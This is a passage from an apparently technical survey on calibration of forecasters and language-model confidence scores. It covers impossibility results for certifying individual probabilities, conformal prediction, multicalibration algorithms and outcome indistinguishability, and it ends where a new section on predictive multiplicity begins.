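Ignorant forecasters face some obstacles. V'yugin (2008) proved in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* that a broad class of computable randomized methods can't pass calibration tests for every computable selection rule based on past outcomes. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which probably can't be done efficiently. Comparing forecasters is also easier than judging one alone. Foster and Vohra report that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a fairly simple test can identify that forecaster.

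The defensive methods also work only if each outcome is known before the next forecast. A language model usually gets no feedback on its earlier answers during a test, so it can't correct its errors in this way. Good calibration on new questions is therefore somewhat better evidence about a language model than about a forecaster who gets daily feedback. It is still weak evidence of knowledge about each question, because a model can be calibrated by giving its overall success rate as the probability for every question.

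### Is failure typical?

Deterministic forecasters, who don't choose at random, are miscalibrated on some sequences of outcomes. Dawid argued that these bad sequences are rare, because any coherent forecaster gives the set of its own bad sequences a probability of zero. Belot (2013) replies in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* that, by another standard measure of size, almost all sequences are bad.

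In Belot's proof, two players take turns extending a weather record by as many days as they like. One wants a particular forecaster to be calibrated, and the other, the spoiler, doesn't. On each turn, the spoiler makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. The spoiler keeps going until the average error is at least 1/4, either on the days with forecasts below one half or on the remaining days. A long enough turn always achieves this, whatever the earlier record. The other player may bring the errors back down, but the spoiler can raise them again on every turn, so they never settle at zero.

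Because the spoiler can always win, the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a *meagre* set, which topologists treat as negligibly small. There are only countably many computable forecasters, and the union of countably many meagre sets is also meagre. So in this sense, on a typical sequence, every computable forecaster that doesn't randomize is miscalibrated.

Belot argues against the view that rational people must have coherent probabilities, because it requires them to be certain of success even when they know that success is rare among the possibilities. This is a good objection to the certainty, but a weaker reason to expect failure in practice. A set of sequences can have probability one and still be topologically small, or meagre. If we toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability one, but the sequences in which it settles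 at any value form a meagre set. In a topologically typical sequence, the proportion of wet days would swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. We have no particular reason to expect rain, or a language model's mistakes, to behave like that.

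## Why finite data cannot certify a probability for one case

Dawid's successful forecasters must eventually agree, but only over an endless sequence of cases. An evaluator has a finite record, and most cases appear in it only once. Statisticians have proved that such a record can't confirm that a forecaster's probability is right for each individual case, no matter how long it is or how we analyse it. The proofs rest on a few assumptions, and there are several ways to avoid this result by changing them, but each has a drawback.

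### Two worlds with the same data

Imrey and Dawid's argument about offenders who share the same risk and offenders whose outcomes are fixed also applies to language models. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Every answer might have a 70% chance of being right, or 70% of the answers might be certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong.

If no question comes up twice, we can't use test results to tell these worlds apart. Yet the confidence of 0.7 is exactly correct for every question in the first world and wrong by 0.3 or 0.7 for every question in the second.

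The results below extend the argument to cases with any amount of recorded detail, and to any test that anyone could design.

### No test can confirm individual calibration

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) considers outcomes on a numerical scale, such as a neighbourhood's crime rate. For each input $x$, the forecaster gives a probability distribution. Let $h[x](y)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $y$. If the forecast for $x$ is correct, the outcome $Y$ will fall below the forecast's median half the time, below its 10% point a tenth of the time, and so on, so $h[x](Y)$ is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1.

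*Individual calibration* requires this for every input. Ordinary calibration requires it only on average, so a forecaster could pass with medians that were always too low for men and too high for women. The error at $x$ is the distance between the actual distribution of $h[x](Y)$ and the even one:

$$\mathrm{err}(x)=\int_0^1\bigl|\Pr[\,h[x](Y)\le r\,]-r\,\bigr|\,dr.$$

A deterministic forecaster has zero error only if its forecast matches the true distribution.

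Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on any test that examines $n$ cases and a deterministic forecaster, then passes or fails the forecaster. Their result assumes that each individual input has probability zero, so inputs never repeat. If the forecaster passes with probability $\kappa$ in one world, there is another world in which it passes with probability at least $\kappa$ even though its error is at least 1/4 at every input.

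We build the second world by drawing one outcome $g(x)$ for each input from that input's true distribution and keeping it fixed. If no input repeats, the data have the same distribution whether we draw the outcomes before or after the inputs. Averaged over the random draw of $g$, the forecaster therefore still passes with probability $\kappa$. For at least one $g$, it must pass with probability at least $\kappa$, and we use that $g$ for the second world.

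There, $h[x](Y)$ has only one possible value, $c=h[x](g(x))$, and the error is

$$\int_0^c r\,dr+\int_c^1(1-r)\,dr=\frac{c^2+(1-c)^2}{2}\ \ge\ \frac14.$$

The error is smallest when $c=1/2$, which means that the outcome lies exactly at the forecast's median.

Suppose a perfect forecaster passes a test 95% of the time. Then, for any sample size, there is a world in which the same forecaster is wrong about every input and still passes at least 95% of the time. No training method can guarantee individual calibration either, because we could use the guarantee itself as a test.

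The proof behind the figure of 1/4 compares a spread-out forecast with an outcome that can't vary, but Zhao and colleagues point out in an appendix that it also works if each outcome varies slightly around $g(x)$. The obstacle is that one outcome per input gives no information about how much that input's outcome varies.

The theorem limits what a test can confirm, but tests can still expose bad forecasts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability of success and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. It tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve, but its probabilities were far too high overall, so they can't all have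 been right individually. Even if their sum had matched the number of conjectures solved, we still wouldn't know whether the probability for any particular conjecture was right.

### Confidence intervals for a single probability

Perhaps an exact probability is too much to ask for, and we should settle for a range. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied this for yes-or-no outcomes. Let $\pi(x)$ be the true probability that the outcome is 1 for input $x$. A method looks at $n$ past cases and returns an interval $C(x)$ for each new input. We require that

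$$\Pr\bigl[\pi(X_{n+1})\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr]\ge 1-\alpha$$

whatever the distribution of the data. With $\alpha=0.1$, this is a 90% interval. The requirement is fairly weak, because it allows the interval to miss more often for some kinds of case if it misses less often for others.

Suppose we require an interval to contain the true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the data distribution. Barber proved that if inputs never repeat, any such interval must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. For example, suppose every case is a fair coin toss and we have seen a billion of them. We must choose the interval for the next toss before seeing the result, so to contain that result 90% of the time, the interval must contain both 0 and 1 at least 80% of the time. It therefore usually covers the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of a narrow range around 0.5.

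The proof again uses a second world, this time built from a very long list of inputs. Each input has its own fixed probability $Z$, drawn at random with an average of $\pi(x)$, and the $n$ cases are drawn from this list. If the list is much longer than $n^2$, the sample will probably contain no repeats, and the data will look just as they did in the original world. But the true probability for each input is now its own $Z$, so the interval must contain $Z$ at least 90% of the time.

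We can choose how to draw $Z$. If $\pi(x)=0.5$ everywhere, let $Z$ be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The chance that $Z$ falls inside an interval then equals the interval's length, so the average length must be at least 0.9.

If $\pi(x)=0.2$ everywhere, let $Z$ be 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, as required. Even if the interval always contains 0, its average length $L$ must satisfy

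$$0.6+0.4L\ge 0.9,$$

so $L\ge 0.75$. In general, for a true probability $t$ of at most 1/2, the minimum is $1-\alpha/(2t)$ if $t$ is greater than $\alpha$, and $t/(2\alpha)$ if it isn't (for $\alpha$ below 1/2). Probabilities above 1/2 mirror those below.

| True probability for every case | Minimum average length of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 |
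| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.05 |

More data can't shorten these intervals. If we could assume that all the cases had the same probability, 10,000 of them would give a 90% interval around 0.5 with a length of about 0.016. Without that assumption, the minimum length is 0.9, even if all the cases do have the same probability, because the data can't rule out that the probabilities vary from case to case.

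Barber also showed how to get close to the minimum when the data allow good estimates of $\pi(x)$. When the true probability is 0.5, the best method ignores the data completely, returning the range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise.

### Related results on predicting outcomes

Barber credits earlier versions of the first theorem to Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 2001, and to a 2005 book by Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved a similar result for *conformal prediction*, a method that puts a range around a model's prediction. In its simplest form, we measure the model's errors on past cases and make the range wide enough that it would have contained the outcome in slightly more than 90% of those cases. If the cases are exchangeable, the range will contain the next outcome at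 least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is poor.

Vovk, Lei and Wasserman showed that the range can't be right 90% of the time for every input separately unless it is infinitely long on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose we want to predict house prices, and one house has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each draw and always costs a trillion dollars. A sample of 1,000 houses would almost certainly miss it, but the guarantee has to hold for that house too. The same argument works for any house and any price, so the range can't safely leave out any price.

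*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility result from the theory of statistical tests, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) develops a weaker, achievable guarantee.

*Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) covers an even harder problem. A statin's effect on one patient is the difference between the patient's outcomes with and without the drug, and nobody observes both. Any range for this difference that is valid without further assumptions is uninformative, even with unlimited data and even if the recorded facts about patients fully account for who gets the drug. This supports Fuller's warning that a fall in average risk from 3% to 2% doesn't reveal what the drug does for a particular patient.

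### Settling for averages

One alternative is to replace the probability for a single case with an average over similar cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues divide the possible inputs into groups in advance and estimate the average outcome in each group. Ordinary statistical methods work well here because each group can contain many observed cases. They also describe a smoother version that weights each past case by its similarity to the new one. Both versions give a frequency in a reference class, and someone has to choose the groups or the measure of similarity.

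Evaluators already group questions by sorting confidence values into bins, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that they can hardly avoid doing so. Suppose a model's confidences are all slightly different but close to 0.7, and the model is perfectly calibrated, so its expected calibration error is zero. Any upper limit on this error that is valid for every distribution with 95% certainty must still, at least 95% of the time, be no lower than the average distance between confidence and outcome. That distance is about 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

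For the binned error, a useful limit is easy to get. We take the measured value and add

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails. With 10,000 answers and 95% certainty, this adds only 0.024. The catch is that a low binned error doesn't imply a low error without bins.

### Assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities

We could also assume that $\pi(x)$ changes only gradually with $x$. This rules out the worlds in the proofs, where neighbouring inputs have unrelated probabilities. We can then learn about a new case from its neighbours, and with enough data the interval shrinks towards a single value.

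The amount of data we need to estimate $\pi$ accurately grows very fast with the number of features. If $\pi$ can't change faster than some fixed rate, the typical error of a standard method that averages over neighbours shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4 million times as much with 20.

We also cannot verify the assumption from the data alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two graphs that contain the same scattered points. In one, the true curve is smooth and the points are noisy, while in the other the curve is jagged and passes close to every point. No test can establish that the true curve is smooth, so an interval that relies on smoothness is only as trustworthy as our other reasons for assuming smoothness.

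Höltgen accepts that every prediction needs some assumption that the future will resemble the past in a relevant way. He proves a result that supports one version of this assumption, which is that a method that has been well calibrated on some sets of cases will probably be well calibrated on similar sets. This is a reasonable basis for using forecasts, but it applies to sets of cases rather than single cases, and we still need experience to judge which similarities are relevant.

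### Repeated cases

The proofs also fail if the same input comes up more than once. Suppose a forecaster gives an input the probability $v$ and its true probability is $p$. From one outcome $y$ we can calculate the squared error $(y-v)^2$, which has an expected value of

$$(p-v)^2+p(1-p).$$

The first term is the forecaster's mistake and the second is the unavoidable variation in the outcome. One outcome per input gives us only their sum. If we have two independent outcomes for the same input, the product of the errors, $(y_1-v)(y_2-v)$, has expected value $(p-v)^2$.

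For example, suppose a forecaster gives every input a probability of 0.6. The squared error averages 0.24 whether each outcome has a 60% chance of being 1 or 60% of the inputs always give 1 and the others always give 0. If we observe two independent outcomes for each input and multiply their errors (each outcome minus 0.6), the products average zero in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, use a statistic like this to work out how much repetition we need. If there are $M$ equally common inputs, a sample of $n$ cases contains about $n^2/(2M)$ pairs with the same input. So a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 such pairs if there are 10,000 possible inputs, but probably one or none if there are a million. When $M$ is much larger than $n^2$, the intervals can't shrink. When it is much smaller, their minimum length is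 roughly proportional to

$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}},$$

so four times as much data can halve it. If some inputs are more common than others, $M$ is roughly the number of inputs needed to account for most of the cases.

The intervals can become short even when most inputs never appear in the sample, because Lee and Barber use the repeated inputs to estimate how far off a model's predictions typically are, then put the same margin around every prediction. The margin will be small only if the predictions are good. The guarantee is still an average over cases, so a particular case may be one of the 10% that the intervals miss. Lee and Barber also show that knowing how common each input is doesn't lower the intervals' minimum length.

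### Randomized forecasts

Zhao and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the forecaster randomizes each forecast. This makes individual calibration possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how much an outcome varies. Foster and Vohra's forecasters also randomized, but to escape the opponent in Oakes's theorem.

Suppose the outcome for some input is always 50. The forecaster draws a number $r$ at random between 0 and 1, then positions a bell-shaped forecast so that a fraction $r$ of it lies below 50. Over many draws, the outcome falls below the forecast's median half the time, below its 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on for every other percentile. The forecaster is individually calibrated for this input, even though the outcome never changes.

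A real forecaster doesn't know that the outcome will be 50, so Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to bring $h[x,r](y)$ close to $r$ on past cases. We can use a finite sample to check whether the network succeeds on new cases, because we know $r$ and $y$ for each case in the sample.

A useless forecaster can pass this check by spreading its forecast so widely that a fraction of about $r$ of the probability lies below every realistic value, whatever the input. Training therefore also has to reward narrow forecasts, which conflicts with the aim of calibration. In predictions of neighbourhood crime rates, putting more weight on calibration almost always improved calibration in the worst-served groups but made the forecasts less precise.

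In a simulation of a bank, the randomized forecasts worked better than standard ones when customers applied for loans to exploit the bank's mistakes, but worse when customers applied at random. This makes sense because randomized forecasts prevent anyone from relying on a particular mistake but add noise to every decision.

The method has a serious drawback for a single user. The forecast depends partly on a random draw unrelated to the user's case, and averaging several draws to remove this noise also removes the individual calibration. The method also applies only to numerical outcomes. Zhao and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right, for future work.

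### Which assumptions hold for a language model?

The assumption that inputs never repeat is not strictly true for language models, because questions are finite strings of text and some are very common. But a test with 10,000 questions would fall below Lee and Barber's threshold only if there were far fewer than 100 million typical inputs. There are probably many more than that, because people word their questions in so many ways, often after a long conversation. The theorems should therefore be a good guide for open-ended questions, but they matter less for a narrow service that asks the model to choose among a few thousand standard requests.

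The theorems also assume that all cases come independently from one fixed distribution. An evaluator can meet this assumption by drawing test questions at random, but the questions users ask will change over time. That change makes certification harder, so it does not remove the limits the theorems establish.

The probability of a correct answer probably doesn't change smoothly with a question's wording. "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?" differ by one character and have opposite answers. A model could call both numbers prime with the same confidence and be wrong only about 91. The probability may change gradually with some feature of the model's internal processing, but we would need evidence for that from outside the test results.

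Repetition is more promising because we can ask a model the same question many times. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, compares a model's stated chance of answering a question correctly with how often its sampled answers to that question are correct. If we draw 100 independent answers, a formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a 90% interval that extends at most 12 percentage points either side of the observed fraction of correct answers, without assuming anything about other questions.

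But this interval is for the model's success rate on the question, not for the probability that a particular answer is correct. Even with sampling, ordinary calibration tests still need averages over many questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) samples several answers to each question to find the model's confidence, but still assesses calibration over all the questions together.

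The second of the two worlds may be the real one for the answer about two medicines. The medicines either interact or they don't, so the answer will be either right every time someone checks it or wrong every time. An evaluator can still certify that about 90% of such answers are right within a large group chosen in advance, and can ask for the same guarantee in many overlapping groups at once.

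## Calibration within many overlapping groups

The question about two medicines belongs to many groups, such as medical questions, short questions and questions in English. A developer can require the model's confidence to match its accuracy in each of these groups instead of choosing one.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call this requirement *multicalibration*. Take a list of groups, which may overlap. A predictor $p$ is multicalibrated on the list if

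$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x\in S,\ p(x)=v\,]=v$$

for every group $S$ on the list and every value $v$ that the predictor uses. Ordinary calibration is the case in which the only group is the whole population. In practice, the requirement allows a small error and ignores combinations of group and value that contain very few cases.

A group can go on the list only if a simple program can tell from the input whether a case belongs to it. The group must also make up at least some fixed share of the population, so that we can measure how often the outcome occurs within it. These conditions still allow a very large number of groups. If we know 20 yes-or-no facts about each case, we can define a group by fixing the values of any four, which gives 77,520 groups. Each case belongs to 4,845 of them. If the facts are independent and each holds for half the cases, every one of these groups contains a sixteenth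 of the population.

Multicalibration was originally meant to make predictions fairer. Suppose few people in a poor district repay loans, and a bank gives everyone there a probability of repaying equal to the district's repayment rate. Its forecasts are calibrated within the district, but they hurt the residents who would have repaid. If a simple program could pick out those residents from the bank's own data, multicalibration would require higher forecasts for them.

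Multicalibration also makes a model's calibration less dependent on the choice of test questions, because a model that is calibrated within each subject stays calibrated when only the mix of subjects changes.

### Finding and correcting errors

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that builds such a predictor from past cases. It begins with a forecast of 1/2 for every case and then repeats these steps:

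1. Take a group from the list and pick out the members whose current forecasts are roughly equal. Skip them if there are too few.
2. Compare their average forecast with how often the outcome occurred among them.
3. If the two differ by more than the permitted error, add the difference to the forecasts of all these members.
4. Stop when no group on the list needs a correction.

We can also start from an existing predictor, such as a language model's confidence. Suppose a model answered 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and got 800 right. The list of groups has three entries: all the questions, the medical questions, and the questions that ask for a number, such as a dose or a date.

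| Questions | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, asking for a number | 200 | 100 |
| Other medical | 200 | 160 |
| Not medical, asking for a number | 200 | 180 |
| All others | 400 | 360 |

The model is calibrated overall, but it gets only 65% of the medical questions and 70% of the numerical ones right. We need four corrections if we always choose the one that lowers the Brier score most.

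| Answers corrected | Number | Old confidence | New confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 400 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.1510 |
| All those still at 0.80 | 600 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.1450 |
| Numerical, at 0.65 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.1405 |
| Medical, at 0.65 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.1360 |

The Brier score starts at 0.16. The third correction makes the medical group miscalibrated, because removing the numerical questions leaves medical answers that have a confidence of 0.65 but are right 80% of the time. The fourth correction fixes this.

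Medical questions that ask for a number aren't a group on the list, but the algorithm still isolates them, because after the first correction the numerical questions with a confidence of 0.65 are exactly the medical ones. The same would happen at the rodeo if thousands of Canadian former scouts had attended. Once every former scout had a forecast of 10%, the Canadians with that forecast would be the former scouts, and we could compare the forecast with what they did. The algorithm would skip this comparison if there were only five of them.

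### Why the process ends

Consider a set of cases with the same forecast $p$, and let $g$ be the true gap, the average of $y-p$ over the set. If we add $s$ to the forecasts, the average squared error within the set falls by

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-p-s)^2]=2sg-s^2=g^2-(g-s)^2.$$

Shifting a set's forecasts by exactly the gap $g$ lowers the Brier score within that set by $g^2$. If the set makes up a share $w$ of the population, the overall Brier score falls by $wg^2$. In the example, the first correction lowers the overall score by 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.009. A shift based on a sample won't be exact, but it still lowers the score if it misses $g$ by less than $|g|$.

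The Brier score is 0.25 when every forecast is 1/2, and it can't fall below zero. Suppose we start with these forecasts and correct only gaps of at least 0.1 in sets that contain at least 1% of the cases. Each exact correction lowers the score by at least 0.0001, so we can make at most 2,500 corrections, however many groups are on the list. A correction in one group can worsen another group's calibration, but the process can't return to an earlier set of forecasts because every correction lowers the score.

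In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles it. Computing time is a greater difficulty, because we may have to search the whole list of groups for an error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a much faster search that worked for every list would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe is hard.

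Engineers also have to decide which groups to list. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using decision trees to search for groups of cases where the forecasts are off. The trees divide cases by simple questions about their features. The method treats the current forecast as another feature and repeats the search after each round of corrections. Meta uses it on hundreds of its models. In a comparison of more than 120 models, it lowered the ordinary expected calibration error for 86% of them. This shows that multicalibration is practical at scale, although ordinary calibration error doesn't measure calibration within groups.

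### Forecasts that pass every feasible test

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) approaches the same goal through tests. Pick a person $i$ at random from a population. In the real world, the person has an outcome $o_i^*$, which is 1 or 0. In a simulated world, we draw an outcome $\tilde o_i$ that is 1 with the predictor's probability $\tilde p_i$. A test $A$ examines a person and an outcome and then accepts or rejects. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a set of tests if every test in the set satisfies

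$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i,o_i^*)\text{ accepts}]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)\text{ accepts}]\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose half of a population is certain to have the outcome and half is certain not to. If a simple program can tell the halves apart, a forecast of 1/2 for everyone fails. A test can pick a person at random from the population and accept if that person is in the first half and doesn't have the outcome. It never accepts with real outcomes, but it accepts a quarter of the time with outcomes simulated from the forecast.

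Now suppose that no feasible program can identify which half a person belongs to noticeably better than by guessing. No feasible test can then tell the real outcomes from coin tosses, and 1/2 is the best feasible forecast for everyone, even though it is wrong by 1/2 for each person. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that a forecast equals a person's true probability, just as passing the tests of individual calibration couldn't. But the obstacle here is a lack of computing power, not a lack of repeated cases, so it could remain even if we saw many outcomes for each person.

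Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes and must work out which. The table shows what else the board may use at each level, and how large a predictor may need to be to pass. The size of the board's tests is $s$, the number of queries a test may make is $q$, and the length of a patient's file in bits is $d$.

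| Level | What else the board may use | Sufficient size of predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample access | The forecast for each patient in the sample | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle access | Forecasts for any other patients it asks about | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code access | The program itself | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

Sample access is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. For any group $S$ and forecast $v$, a test can accept exactly those patients who are in $S$, have forecast $v$ and survive. Let $w$ be the share of patients who are in $S$ and have that forecast, and $r$ the fraction of them who survive. The test accepts with probability $wr$ in the real world and $wv$ in the simulated one. The difference, $w|r-v|$, is large only if the predictor is badly off for a sizeable set of patients. Conversely, any test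 at this level is a rule for accepting certain combinations of patient, forecast and outcome, and we can turn that rule into groups. At the first level, the board can't see the forecasts, so only the average forecast in each group has to be right. Gopalan and Hu describe ordinary calibration in the same terms, with tests that see only the forecast and the outcome.

The stronger levels require far larger predictors. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 100, which multiplies the predictor's size at the second level but appears in the exponent at the third. Dwork and colleagues show that some increase of this kind is probably unavoidable, because if counting groups of mutually connected points in a network is as hard as it seems, some predictors at the third level must be vastly larger than the tests they have to pass. An auditor with query access can use the predictor's answers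 to easier problems to check its answers to harder ones, and so run tests that would otherwise take too long. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of the risk instruments used in courts should at least be able to query them, since historical predictions alone allow much weaker tests.

### Emily's score

The philosopher Lily Hu (2024; not the Hu of Gopalan and Hu) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* against the view, held by many writers on fairness, that a score calibrated within groups "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. In her example, an algorithm gives people a risk score of 8, meaning a probability of 80%. The table shows how often the outcome occurs in eight equally large groups of people with this score.

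| Race and age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated within each race, each age and each combination of the two, since every row averages 80%. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her probability is 80% if we class her by race or age, 67.5% if we class her by sex and 70% if we use all three. The score has a definite meaning for Emily only if we know which of these classes is the right one.

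Hu doesn't think a longer list of groups solves this. Any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated in the group of people it is wrong about, so only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every group. The list would have to contain the right class for every individual, which Hu calls "a dazzlingly tall order". If we could find each person's right class, we could look up the frequency there and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score. Hu also considers a more modest claim, that calibrated scores mean the same thing on average for groups such as men and women. She replies that this is "cold comfort" to individuals, who want to know about their own scores.

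We can usually identify the group of people a predictor is wrong about only after seeing the outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of those days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that its two sunny days were as sunny as the other city's and should have had the same 20% forecast. But nobody could have told those two days from the rainy ones in advance. We shouldn't require a predictor to be calibrated for groups like this, because it can't take account of a group that nobody could have identified beforehand.

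On this view, a score's meaning depends on the facts and computing power available to the person using it. The records in Emily's case include sex, so men and women belong on the list. If the list contains every combination of race, age and sex, and each has enough members, the algorithm keeps making corrections until Emily's forecast is 70%. Someone who knows only her race, age and sex then has no group frequency that conflicts with that forecast. Nobody had to decide which class was right for Emily, because the algorithm required agreement with all of them. This also answers the objection that calibration is useful only to people who don't need it, since the algorithm doesn't rely on a method for finding each person's right class.

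This seems a good defence of multicalibrated scores for a decision-maker who works from a fixed set of records, but anyone who uses it must concede a lot to Hu. If we learn that Emily has a disability that the records don't mention, her score may no longer be a good guide. As we add facts, the groups that fit her best become too small to measure. Two predictors can also be calibrated on the same list of groups and give her different scores. Hu accepts that multicalibration may make predictions more accurate and denies only that it gives everyone's score the same meaning. Hu's objection stands if everyone's score must have the same meaning whatever else we might learn about them.

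### Groups of questions

A language model's questions and answers don't come with labels such as race or age, so the groups have to come from their content. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) form groups by clustering questions with similar numerical representations and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it requires at least high-school knowledge.

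They tested four small models on six sets of questions, with P(True) as the initial confidence. For MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, they also measured the error within each real subject area, using groups based on the yes-or-no questions. The table gives the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their squared errors. *Rescaling* is an ordinary method that applies one adjustment to all the answers, without using groups.

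| Subject | Original | Rescaled | Multicalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Law | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Computer science | 29 | 19 | 16 |
| Security | 39 | 19 | 15 |
| Religion | 30 | 26 | 25 |

Multicalibration greatly reduced the errors within most subjects, but simple rescaling achieved most of that improvement. The models' original confidence was so poorly calibrated that one overall adjustment helped almost everywhere. Accounting for the groups brought some further improvement in computer science and security, but very little in medicine.

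The multicalibrated column comes from a modified algorithm. The basic version overfitted, and its Brier score on MMLU was 0.252, compared with 0.228 for rescaling. Detommaso and colleagues changed it to correct larger sets of answers, skip small ones and stop when the error on separate validation data no longer fell. This lowered the score to 0.225. The proof that every correction helps assumes that we can measure the gaps accurately, so applying it in practice takes some care.

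Groups can also be based on the people or languages involved. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, had language models write biographies, split them into individual claims and gave each claim a confidence. They grouped the claims by the subject's attributes, such as gender. Ordinary methods calibrated the claims well overall but not within these groups, and multicalibration improved the results both within the groups and overall. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tests eight families of models in more than 100 languages and finds that calibration differs systematically between English and the other languages. One of its remedies is to choose, for each language, which of a model's internal layers to read the confidence from.

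*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) also defines groups by how a model reasoned before it answered. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. A second language model read that reasoning and answered questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step.

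Their clearest example comes from computer-security questions in MMLU. After multicalibration on topics alone, answers with confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when the model had considered several plausible answers, average confidence was 75.6% and accuracy was only 50.0%. For the other 53 answers, the figures were 76.4% and 90.6%. The samples are small and the researchers chose this case as an illustration, so the Brier scores on new questions from four data sets are stronger evidence.

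| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary calibration) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% and left the errors within topics about the same. On three of the four data sets, the reasoning groups alone did better than the topics alone. They also calibrated the model better within topics than ordinary calibration did, even though the algorithm had no information about the topics. The same signs of uncertainty seem to accompany the same kind of error in many subjects. PopQA was the exception among the four data sets, so the best list of groups depends on the questions.

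Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can lower the final Brier score only if they contain information about the errors that the original groups lack. Even then an improvement isn't certain, because a longer list of groups can change the order of the corrections and therefore the final predictor. All these guarantees are for questions like those in the data used for the corrections. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the guarantees don't cover prompts written to defeat the method.

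A developer who used only topics would have shown about 76% beside all of those computer-security answers. If the developer also used the reasoning groups, some of the answers should get about 50% and others about 90%, even though the model, questions and answers are the same.

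## When two calibrated models disagree about the same case

Predictors A and B gave different probabilities to all 100 answers, although both were perfectly calibrated. Trained models can disagree in this way too. Researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when several models predict about equally well overall but give different predictions for the same individual. A bank or hospital has to pick one of these models, and its choice may decide what happens to a particular person.

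### How often good models disagree

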